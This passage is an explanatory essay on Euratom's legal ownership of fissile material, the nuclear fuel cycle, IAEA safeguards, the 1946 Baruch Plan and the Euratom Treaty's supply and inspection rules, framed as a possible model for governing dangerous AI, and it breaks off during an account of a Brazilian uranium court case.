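# Euratom ownership of nuclear material, international fuel banks, and what they suggest for dangerous AI

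## Why access to reactor fuel carries a weapons risk

Since 1958, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has legally owned the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, although power companies there hold the material, load it into reactors and trade it. Fuel banks, which have existed since 2010, are reserves of reactor fuel material for countries whose normal supply has failed. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, each keep one.

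Both arrangements respond to the same problem. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, and the plants that enrich it can also produce material for a bomb. A country that builds its own enrichment plants secures its fuel supply, but it could also build a weapon sooner, whether or not it wants one. Without such plants, it has to rely on foreign sellers.

### From the mine to the reactor

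Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, or kinds of uranium atom. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily and releases the energy that a reactor turns into electricity. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and does not split as easily. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and raising the share to that level is called enrichment.

Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU). At 20% or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), the range usable for weapons, though weapons programmes usually aim for 90% or above. The IAEA uses the 20% threshold, according to *The Devil's Work*, an article on the physics of enrichment. Some research reactors run on fuel close to that threshold, but a country that only wants electricity usually has no reason to enrich uranium beyond a few percent.

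The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, describes the whole process in its *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*. Mills near the mine crush the ore, dissolve out the uranium (usually with sulfuric acid) and dry the result into uranium oxide powder. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. Enrichment plants need a gas because they separate the isotopes by spinning it in thousands of fast centrifuges, where the slightly heavier molecules with uranium-238 drift towards the wall. The plants produce enriched uranium and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, called tails.

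A fabrication plant then turns the enriched gas back into an oxide, bakes it into ceramic pellets and seals the pellets in metal tubes. Bundles of these tubes are the fuel assemblies that go into the reactor. Until it is made into assemblies, one customer's LEU is much like another's apart from the enrichment level, but an assembly fits only the reactor design it was made for. A reserve of LEU therefore helps a country only if a fabricator can still make the right assemblies from it.

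The World Nuclear Association gives typical yearly quantities for a reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts, a common size for a large unit:

| Stage | Quantity in one year |
|---|---|
| Mining | 20,000 to 400,000 tonnes of ore, depending on its grade |
| Milling | 249 tonnes of uranium oxide, containing 211 tonnes of uranium |
| Conversion | 312 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride |
| Enrichment | 35.9 tonnes of enriched hexafluoride, containing 24.3 tonnes of uranium at 4.5% |
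| Fabrication | 27.6 tonnes of uranium dioxide fuel |
| Used fuel | 27.6 tonnes, including about 280 kg of plutonium and similar elements |

The plutonium in the last row forms inside the reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. About half of the plutonium formed this way splits in the reactor and supplies around a third of its energy. The other half stays in the fuel. When operators take the fuel out, it is hot and intensely radioactive, and consists of about 96% uranium, 3% waste and 1% plutonium.

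Some countries plan to bury used fuel as it is. Others reprocess it in plants that cut up the rods, dissolve them in acid and separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste. Fabricators can mix the plutonium with uranium to make new reactor fuel. But separated plutonium can also be used in weapons, and it is no longer surrounded by the intense radiation that keeps people away from used fuel.

### Measuring enrichment

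A power company usually supplies its own uranium to an enrichment plant and pays the plant to enrich it. According to an MIT course note, the cost is directly proportional to the number of separative work units (SWU), a measure of the effort of separation, that the job requires.

One SWU is one kilogram of separative work. The kilogram is a little misleading, because nothing in the plant weighs that much. It comes from multiplying quantities of uranium by a pure number, the value function:

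V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture of the isotopes and rises as the material gets closer to being purely one or the other. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(xp) + T × V(xt) − F × V(xf)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and xp, xt and xf are their shares of uranium-235.

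Take one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5%, made from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.25%. No uranium disappears on the way, so the feed must equal the product plus the tails, and the uranium-235 must balance too. Those two conditions fix the amount of feed:

F = (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg

The remaining 8.22 kg leave as tails. The value function comes to 2.780 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives:

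SWU = 2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869) = 6.87

So a kilogram of this fuel takes about 9.2 kg of natural uranium and 6.9 SWU.

A buyer can use less uranium by paying for more enrichment work, which extracts more of the uranium-235 from the feed and leaves less in the tails. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 5% takes 10.4 kg of feed and 7.9 separative work units (SWU) with tails at 0.25%, or 9.4 kg and 8.9 SWU with tails at 0.20%. Buyers prefer the lower tails when uranium is expensive and enrichment is cheap.

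The reactor in the table needs 24.3 tonnes of enriched uranium each year. At the rates in the worked example, producing that takes about 224 tonnes of natural uranium and 167,000 SWU. The World Nuclear Association assumes slightly poorer tails, at 0.22%, and calculates 211 tonnes and 182,000 SWU. A World Nuclear University lecture (2025) gives lower figures for a reactor of the same size, with 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.75% and 120,000 SWU. The differences come from assumptions about the fuel and how the operator runs the reactor, but the estimates are of the same general size.

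According to the same lecture, an enrichment plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year can supply about eight such reactors. World capacity in 2022 was 61.5 million SWU a year, and four companies ran nearly all of it. The World Nuclear Association lists Russia's Rosatom at 27.1 million, the British, Dutch and German company Urenco at 17.9 million, China's CNNC at 8.9 million and France's Orano at 7.5 million. Enrichment plants are expensive and politically sensitive, which keeps newcomers out. Most countries with reactors therefore buy from very few sellers, and they have good reason to worry about what happens if those sellers refuse.

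### Why the plants are sensitive

The same centrifuge technology can enrich uranium to the few percent of uranium-235 used in reactor fuel or to much higher levels. The early enrichment takes the most work, because a plant has to process a great deal of uranium-238 to make even low-enriched fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields only 120 to 130 kg of this fuel, so any further enrichment starts with much less material and takes little extra effort by comparison. A country with an enrichment plant and a stock of low-enriched uranium has already done much of the work of producing weapons material, and it has trained staff and working machines.

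Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons. An operator who wanted highly enriched uranium from a plant built for reactor fuel would have to change how the plant runs, and inspectors with proper access would have a good chance of noticing. The worry is that a government with such a plant could later decide to build weapons, and other countries would have less warning than if it had to build a plant first.

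Reprocessing plants also carry a weapons risk, because they separate plutonium from used fuel. Reactors alone carry much less risk, because fresh low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment, and the plutonium in used fuel stays mixed with radioactive waste until someone separates it. So a country that buys its reactor fuel and leaves the used fuel intact is a much smaller risk than one with its own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Much of nuclear diplomacy has tried to make the first option attractive or to put enrichment and reprocessing plants under some kind of shared control.

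### The treaty bargain

The main international rules are in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty dates from 1968, came into force in 1970, and divides its parties into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other parties promise under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspection of all their civil nuclear material under Article III.

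In return, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Under Article VI, all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty. Governments that want their own enrichment plants read Article IV as covering them, provided that the plants are peaceful and open to inspection, while those that would prefer fewer plants stress that peaceful use must conform to Articles I and II. The treaty does not ban civil enrichment plants in any member state. Article X also lets a state leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government could in principle build a plant lawfully, under inspection, and then withdraw.

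Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, but they agree on less than they once did. Their five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the legal obligations still stand. She also warned the nuclear-weapon states not to count on others keeping their commitments while neglecting disarmament themselves.

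### What safeguards can do

The IAEA carries out the inspections that Article III requires. The agency dates from 1957 and is an autonomous part of the United Nations system, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). It also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, so it has handled both halves of the bargain from the start.

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. *Safeguards explained*, published by the agency, describes them as technical measures for independently verifying that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert material from peaceful uses. Accounting comes first, and the IAEA compares it to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, then check that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to laboratories. They also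 compare the building with its declared design and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave seals and cameras behind. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). As of June 2025, 144 states had also signed an additional protocol (IAEA, 2025), which gives inspectors more information and wider access, chiefly to help them find undeclared activities.

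Safeguards depend on inspectors having access. After North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, the remaining evidence came from satellite pictures, airborne particles and seismic readings, according to a Georgia Tech article on the inspectors' equipment. More recently, the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's governing board, reported that Iran was keeping inspectors away from everything except the Bushehr power plant. The agency therefore could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Safeguards can give warning, and a refusal to admit inspectors is itself a kind of warning, but inspectors cannot stop a determined government.

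### Three instruments and two tests

Governments have tried three other instruments for deciding who owns nuclear material, who may buy it and who gets it in a shortage, which are decisions that inspectors do not make.

Common ownership gives an international body legal title to the material while national users keep it in their plants. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Community owns all "special fissile material" subject to its safeguards, meaning plutonium-239, enriched uranium and uranium-233. A common buyer is a single agency that signs supply contracts for a group of countries, so that members do not outbid one another and the agency knows what comes in. Euratom also has a common buyer, the Supply Agency. A guaranteed reserve is a stock of low-enriched uranium for countries that can no longer get it by ordinary means. The IAEA has kept one in Kazakhstan since 2019.

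An arrangement passes the test of confinement if it kept weapons material in civil use and limited the spread of the plants that can make it. It passes the test of access if the countries that accepted it still got their fuel on acceptable terms. Passing only one test is easy. A ban on all nuclear trade would do well on confinement, while free sale of centrifuges would do well on access. Passing both is hard, and so is proving that the arrangement caused the result, since a country without an enrichment plant may never have wanted one.

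AI raises similar concerns. The most capable models are useful in medicine, science and software, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. A few companies in a few countries control these models. Some proposals for governing AI therefore draw on the nuclear case for a way to keep the dangerous part under common control without shutting everyone else out.

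## Plans for shared ownership of nuclear material, 1946–1957

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, was the first detailed plan for international ownership of nuclear material. The US State Department had asked five consultants how governments could prevent atomic war and still use atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed the committee that appointed them.

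*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) looked first for a system of inspection that would be enough by itself, and found none. Bomb material and reactor fuel go through many of the same steps, so inspectors in a national plant would have to judge what the operators intended. An enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such work. They also expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind the technology and miss a plant built on a principle its inspectors didn't know. Countries running their own plants would also suspect one another, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat.

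The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own the enrichment plants and the reactors that produce plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Nobody else could lawfully do any of this, which would make inspection much easier. A uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

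Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run research reactors and eventually build power stations. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it to them, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the building where it was used. The consultants expected the Authority to generate about half of all atomic power itself, because its reactors would also produce energy while making fuel for everyone else.

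The leased fuel was supposed to be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that left it usable in a reactor but not in a bomb. Scientists soon issued a clarification, which appears with the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, because the public had misunderstood how much safety this gave. The idea has worked fairly well for uranium, since low-enriched fuel is a mixture of this kind, but much less well for separated plutonium.

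The consultants also knew that legal title would not stop an army. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory.

### Why the 1946 plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) asked for "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, a looser demand, and added penalties. Baruch thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system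 was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted disarmament first. His counter-proposal, described in a telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946), was an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and Baruch was asking it to admit foreign surveyors and give up its veto on punishment while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified period. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they had any means of checking on other countries.

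Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The UN commission backed the American approach in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could do nothing without Soviet consent. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The plan collapsed because the two sides could not agree on who would give up what first, so nobody found out whether international ownership would have worked.

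### Public ownership in America and a bank that stayed nearly empty

Public ownership went ahead within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946 (Atomic Energy Commission, first report to Congress). It made the commission, a new civilian body, the owner of the country's fissionable material. A second Act in 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the enriched uranium and plutonium in them and leased it out. Congress did not end compulsory government ownership until 1964.

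Euratom's founders therefore had a working example of private reactors running on publicly owned fuel. Ozga's doctoral thesis, *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001), traces Euratom's ownership of nuclear material to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It identifies the Baruch Plan as the source of Euratom's ideas about multinational control and the supply of raw uranium.

President Eisenhower revived part of the 1946 plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store and guard it and supply it for peaceful uses. His proposal was much less ambitious, since governments would keep their own plants and weapons. The IAEA's Statute, which came into force in 1957, kept the proposal. Members can give the agency material to store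 and supply to others, and the agency can require countries to deposit surplus plutonium from projects it has helped.

In effect, the Statute provided for a fuel bank half a century before the IAEA opened one. The agency arranged some small transfers but never built up a large store, mainly because the countries with material preferred to supply their partners directly. By spring 1956 Eisenhower had announced the release of 20,000 kg of enriched uranium. That June, American officials expected to sign atomic agreements with France, the Netherlands, West Germany, Denmark, Switzerland, Australia and Canada within a week or two, according to papers in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955-1957, Volume IV* (1986). A country with such an agreement had little use for a bank, and the United States kept a direct say over what happened to its uranium.

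American support for Euratom weakened the IAEA's role further. Sterling Cole, the agency's first director general, complained that this support went against the idea of the agency eventually controlling all fissionable material. According to Ozga, Cole said the United States divided countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

### Monnet's plan and the German objection

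In June 1955 the six members of the European Coal and Steel Community (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) chose nuclear energy as one of the next fields to integrate. Jean Monnet, a French official who had been the first head of the Community's executive, formed a committee to press for this integration. In January 1956 the committee proposed that the planned nuclear organisation be the sole owner of all fissile material and use it only for peaceful purposes.

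Monnet explained to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, how this would work when they met in Paris that April. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, April 28, 1956* (1956), he wanted the United States to sell material to Euratom, which would lease it to individual companies and public bodies. National governments would have no allotment to distribute. Euratom would do its own inspections. If a user diverted material, Euratom could take that user to the Community's court, whose decisions would bind national courts.

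Lewis Strauss asked whether this might mean the "socialization" of Europe's atomic industry, and Monnet said it would not. Strauss also pointed out that Washington could not treat European industry better than American industry. American companies could not own their reactor fuel at the time, so it would have been awkward to let German companies own fuel that came from America.

The strongest opposition came from the West German government. Franz Josef Strauss, its minister for atomic affairs, visited Washington in May 1956 and told the State Department that the German cabinet and parliament could not accept Monnet's version. He was willing to accept a European purchasing company, a central register of fuel purchases and any controls needed for safety. But he wanted companies to remain free to buy elsewhere, and he feared that Germany's partners would use Euratom to control it for their own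 benefit.

American officials answered that the United States had a strong commission with strong controls and was still developing a private industry. Strauss replied that the American commission was part of a government. He would have accepted a similar body under a United States of Europe, but no such government existed. His point was reasonable, because American companies that disliked how the commission treated them could turn to Congress, and nobody was proposing to give Euratom a parliament with comparable power.

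At Venice in late May, the Germans reserved their position on ownership and suggested that Euratom have "custody" of the material instead. In June, Walter Hallstein, a senior German official, told the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Euratom would not own the material but would exercise every control that an owner could.

The US government had already said something very similar. In May, Dulles had instructed his embassies that Euratom needed authority over fuel which, "if not ownership, is as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". The Americans wanted a single body that could make binding promises about safeguards, as a national government could. In return they offered more material and more generous terms than the six could get separately. They also hoped that Euratom would tie West Germany to its neighbours and end Franco-German rivalry in nuclear development. But Monnet wanted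 them to insist on legal ownership. In July he asked the US government to tell the Germans that it would not let them pass ownership of American material to private companies.

France's official case for Euratom ownership was that a monopoly would guarantee everyone access without discrimination and make controls effective, according to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* from CVCE, a research centre on European integration. The centre's historians think France mainly wanted to prevent an independent German atomic industry and secure plentiful, cheap material for its own plants. French behaviour gives some support to this reading. The government told parliament that Euratom would control no more than 20% of the French programme, and the French atomic energy authority was trying to buy large amounts of Canadian uranium for itself. France also wanted to keep the option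 of building a bomb.

### Why Britain stayed out

Britain took part in the early talks and then withdrew. Ozga found several reasons in the British files. Officials feared losing Britain's technical lead and having to share nuclear secrets and patents, including some that mattered for defence. They did not want to depend on raw materials outside British control. The civil and military programmes were also so closely linked that it would have been hard to put the civil one under Euratom and keep the military one out.

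Britain had more to lose from joining Euratom than the other countries did, and less to gain, because it already had bombs, reactors and a close nuclear relationship with the United States. The others wanted Euratom mainly for access to technology and fuel that they lacked. British leaders preferred looser cooperation through the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation, a larger group of countries. In early 1959 the prime minister announced an agreement to cooperate with Euratom from outside, as Hansard's *Euratom agreement* records.

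### The bargain of November 1956

By August 1956 the five other governments supported common ownership, West Germany still wanted custody, and the talks were close to deadlock. The Suez crisis helped to restart them by disrupting Europe's oil supply that autumn, which made nuclear power look more urgent. According to CVCE's *Euratom*, France made concessions on the common market, which the six were also negotiating, and Germany became more flexible about Euratom.

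The German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, settled most of the remaining disputes on 6 November. Germany accepted that the Community would have a monopoly on buying nuclear fuel, with a review after a fixed period. The Community could let members buy for themselves if its prices were "abusive" or fuel was very scarce. In exchange, the other five stopped insisting on full ownership. The State Department's summary described a special legal arrangement that would put all fissionable material under the Community's complete control.

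France reopened the ownership question, which had seemed settled, in December, calling both ownership and the monopoly non-negotiable. It also asked for ten years of preferential supply for its own programme. In January 1957 the Dutch proposed letting members keep buying material through their own agreements with other countries. The Americans, who had mostly stayed in the background, now warned that so many exceptions might leave Euratom too weak for the kind of partnership they had offered.

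### What ownership was meant to add

On 1 February 1957, the secretariat of the Conférence intergouvernementale pour le Marché commun et l'Euratom set out the case for ownership in a short *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom*. It began with supporters' most common argument, that Euratom would get better terms from the Americans and British if it based its controls on ownership, as they did. In particular, the Americans might then accept Euratom's inspectors in place of their own. The note probably overstated American insistence on ownership, since Dulles had been willing to accept equivalent powers without legal title. Still, a system that looked like the American one would have been easier to defend in Washington.

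The secretariat also noted that the German Social Democrats, who had opposed an earlier plan for a European army, supported Euratom on the condition that it own the fissile material. The secretariat called this condition ideological. Euratom's ownership of the material was therefore winning votes from the opposition, although it made Adenauer's ministers worry about socialism.

The secretariat thought the strongest argument for ownership might be that it allowed for changes in technology. The negotiators were designing controls for the nuclear industry of 1957. New technology might make those controls ineffective, and the six would then have to negotiate new ones. Ownership would give the Community a legal basis for control whatever happened.

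A custodian has only the powers that the treaty lists, while an owner keeps every right it has not given away, including rights over situations the drafters did not foresee. If someone invented a way of processing plutonium that the inspection rules did not cover, a company could argue that Euratom, as custodian, had no power over it. As owner, the Community could still set conditions on the plutonium's use. Euratom would need inspectors in either case, because ownership would not help anyone find hidden material or count what was in a plant.

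The secretariat pointed out that if a member built nuclear weapons, the bombs would contain Community property, and the Community would be due compensation if one exploded.

According to CVCE, the heads of government and foreign ministers agreed in Paris on 19 and 20 February that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials, so natural uranium could stay in ordinary ownership. The six signed the treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. Adding Euratom ownership had taken little redrafting, because the negotiators had written the text to let Euratom either sell or lease material. The secretariat expected the change to affect how the Community applied the treaty much more than the text itself.

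## What the Euratom Treaty says about ownership, supply and inspection

The treaty that the six governments signed in 1957 is still in force. According to *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald, 2010), a survey by a European Commission lawyer, every later reform of the European treaties has left the treaty's central provisions unchanged. The current text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), covers supply, inspection and ownership in three consecutive chapters that depend on one another. The Community owns only material that its inspectors may check. The inspectors must check, among other things, that holders follow the supply rules, which control how anyone can get the material.

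### What the Community owns

Under Article 86, the Community owns all special fissile material that a member state, company or person produces or imports, provided the material is subject to Euratom safeguards. Ownership passes without a signed transfer, so LEU becomes Community property on import, and plutonium does when it forms in a reactor. Article 84 exempts material that a member state is preparing for military use from safeguards, so the Community does not own it.

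Article 91 leaves everything else to national property law. Natural uranium belongs to whoever bought it. Companies and governments own the reactors and the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Euratom's founders thus settled for much less than the 1946 plan, which would have given an international authority the dangerous plants as well as the material.

The treaty also gives most of the benefits of ownership to the holders. Article 87 grants "the unlimited right of use and consumption" of special fissile material to anyone who has properly obtained it. This right has no end date, and the ownership chapter does not require holders to pay rent. The right is subject only to obligations under the treaty, chiefly those on safeguards, health and safety, and the Supply Agency's right of option. Monnet had wanted Euratom to lease material to its users, which would have let Euratom change the terms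 when a lease expired.

Articles 88 and 89 deal with the money. The Supply Agency keeps a "Special Fissile Materials Financial Account" for the Community, with two entries that normally cancel out. Suppose a power company imports LEU worth €90 million, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Event | Community | Power company |
|---|---|---|
| The LEU becomes Community property | Debit of €90 million | Credit of €90 million |
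| The LEU stays with the company | Credit of €90 million | Debit of €90 million |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

The Community therefore becomes the owner without paying anything, and the holder takes any later gain or loss in the LEU's value. If the company gives the material back, the Supply Agency credits the company with the value again, and the company can demand payment immediately. The Community therefore can't ordinarily use its title to obtain fuel without paying for it.

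### Who may buy and sell

The supply chapter of the *Consolidated version* (Articles 52 to 76) is based on the principle of equal access to sources of supply. It bans practices meant to give some users a privileged position. The Supply Agency may not discriminate between users based on how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions.

The Supply Agency has its own legal personality and finances. The Commission, the Community's executive, appoints its director general, gives it directives and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to how the Agency uses its supply powers can take the matter to the Commission, which must decide within a month.

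One of those powers is the right of option over material produced in the Community. Producers must offer their output to the Supply Agency before using, transferring or storing it. The Agency can buy ownership of natural uranium. The Community already owns special fissile material, so the Agency can buy only the right to use and consume it. Because the commercial value lies in that right, the Community may have to pay to use its own property.

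The producer still has a good deal of freedom. Under Article 62, it keeps possession of special fissile material to use for its own needs, to supply closely connected companies in the Community, or to store if the Agency agrees. It can export the material only through the Agency and with the Commission's authorisation.

The Supply Agency's other main power is the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material comes from inside or outside the Community. Article 60 describes how this was meant to work. Power companies regularly tell the Agency what they need, including the quantity, origin, intended use, delivery date and price. Producers tell it what they can offer. The Agency tells all potential users about the offers and the total demand, invites orders by a deadline and announces the terms on which it can meet them. If supply falls short, it shares out each offer in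 proportion to the orders. With 90 tonnes available and orders for 120, each buyer would get three-quarters of its order.

The drafters designed this procedure for the shortage they expected. But by the time the Supply Agency began work on 1 June 1960, there was a surplus of almost all nuclear materials. Mathijsen, one of Euratom's legal advisers, describes the solution in a 1961 article, *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*. Buyers and sellers negotiated directly under general conditions set by the Agency, then sent the Agency the contract. If it did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract. The Agency could still follow prices and quantities, and companies avoided most of the paperwork. The current rules replaced those of 1960 in 2021, according to the Euratom Supply Agency.

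Article 66 lets users buy directly from outside the Community if the Supply Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at "excessively high prices". This exception follows from the German demand in 1956 for protection against abusive prices. Companies can use it only after the Commission finds that the conditions exist. The Commission grants the right for a year, can extend it if the problem continues, and has a month to object to each proposed contract.

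The treaty has also allowed for a European fuel reserve from the beginning, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create or pay for one. The Agency may build up commercial stocks, and the Commission may decide on emergency stocks, though the Council, where the member governments sit, must approve the financing.

Article 75 exempts processing contracts from the supply chapter. A power company that sends its own uranium to a plant for "processing, conversion or shaping" and then gets it back must notify the Supply Agency, but does not need the Agency to conclude the contract. The same applies if the plant is outside the Community, although the Commission can block the arrangement if it thinks the work would be unsafe, inefficient or wasteful of material. Foreign customers can also use plants inside the Community under this exemption. Their material is subject to safeguards while it is in Europe,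 but the Community does not own it.

The drafters expected to revisit the supply chapter fairly soon. Under Article 76, the Council could confirm the chapter after seven years, and otherwise was supposed to adopt new provisions. The Council did neither, which led to a dispute with France. The Court of Justice ruled that the old provisions would apply until the Council acted, according to *Permanence of Powers*, a 1973 article by Brush about the dispute.

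### How inspectors enforce the rules

Under Article 77, the Commission must make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. It must also check compliance with the supply rules and with the Community's promises to foreign suppliers. Inspection covers source material as well as special fissile material, so it applies to more material than Community ownership does.

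Anyone who runs a plant that makes, separates or uses this material must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. The Commission must also approve the techniques for reprocessing used fuel, to the extent needed for safeguards. Operators keep records so that inspectors can account for the material. According to Mathijsen, plants began sending monthly reports on stocks and movements in June 1959, and the first inspections followed in early 1960.

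Inspectors have the right to access "at all times" the places, data and people they need to see. A government can ask for its officials to accompany the inspectors, but the officials may not delay the inspection. If someone refuses access, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. The IAEA has no comparable procedure when a state refuses access.

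Article 80 lets the Commission require holders to deposit surplus special fissile material that they have recovered and are not using, either with the Supply Agency or in another supervised store. This power resembles the IAEA's power over surplus plutonium, but it is weaker than it looks, because holders are entitled to get the material back as soon as they ask.

Article 83 lists four sanctions, in order of severity, for companies that break the rules. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal to the Court suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. If a member state fails to correct a breach, the Commission can take it to the Court directly, but it cannot use the four sanctions against a government.

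A dispute over Sellafield, the British reprocessing site, shows how cautiously the Commission has used these powers. In 2004 it directed Britain to end continuing breaches of the safeguards rules there. It later decided to take Britain to court but had not filed a case by the time Grunwald wrote in 2010. In 2006 it gave the site's operator a warning, the mildest sanction available. The operator challenged the warning, and the Court removed the case from its register in 2009.

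Britain, Canada and the United States nevertheless trusted the system enough to accept it in place of their own checks, which Mathijsen describes as an exception to their usual policy. Supporters of ownership had hoped for such acceptance in 1957.

### A power company buys enriched uranium

Suppose a Spanish power company needs 24.3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5%, about a year's fuel for a large reactor, and finds an American seller asking €90 million. The company negotiates the deal and pays for the uranium, but only the Supply Agency may conclude the contract. The Agency may ask the company for an advance payment, as security or to help meet the Agency's own long-term commitments to producers.

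When the low-enriched uranium arrives, the Community becomes its owner. The company can keep it, send it to a fabricator and load it into the reactor without asking the Community's permission for each step. The company must keep records, admit inspectors and use the material as declared.

The government may tax the fuel even though it belongs to the Community. Agence Europe's *German duty on nuclear fuel is compatible with EU law* (2015) reports that the Court of Justice accepted a German tax of €145 per gram. The 24.3 tonnes contain about 1.09 tonnes of uranium-235, so the company would owe nearly €159 million at that rate.

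The company also arranges the insurance. When Mathijsen wrote, European governments were drafting a convention that would make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for damage to others, regardless of fault, up to $15 million. A second convention would make governments cover further damage, up to $100 million in total. Neither draft made the fuel's owner liable. If an accident ruins the fuel, or its price falls to €70 million while it is in storage, the company bears the loss.

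Selling the LEU is harder, because the company can sell only its own right to use and consume the material, not the Community's title. A sale to a company in France would need a new contract through the Supply Agency. Mathijsen thought the Community, as owner, could reclaim the material if the Spanish company sent it abroad without authorisation.

If the Spanish company instead bought natural uranium and had a European plant enrich it, the Supply Agency would conclude the contract for the natural uranium, and the company would own that uranium. Enrichment would make it special fissile material and, on the usual reading, Community property. The company would only have to notify the Agency of the enrichment contract. This was in doubt until the Court ruled in a case about Brazilian uranium.

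### The Brazilian uranium case

The Brazilian nuclear company Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) leased uranium to Nuexco, an American trading company that went bankrupt. A plant in Germany had enriched the uranium, and it was in storage there. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, INB argued that the uranium had legally stayed under the Community's control and ownership because no one had asked the Commission for permission to export it. In the litigation, INB and the German company Siemens opposed the Swiss bank UBS and an American power company.

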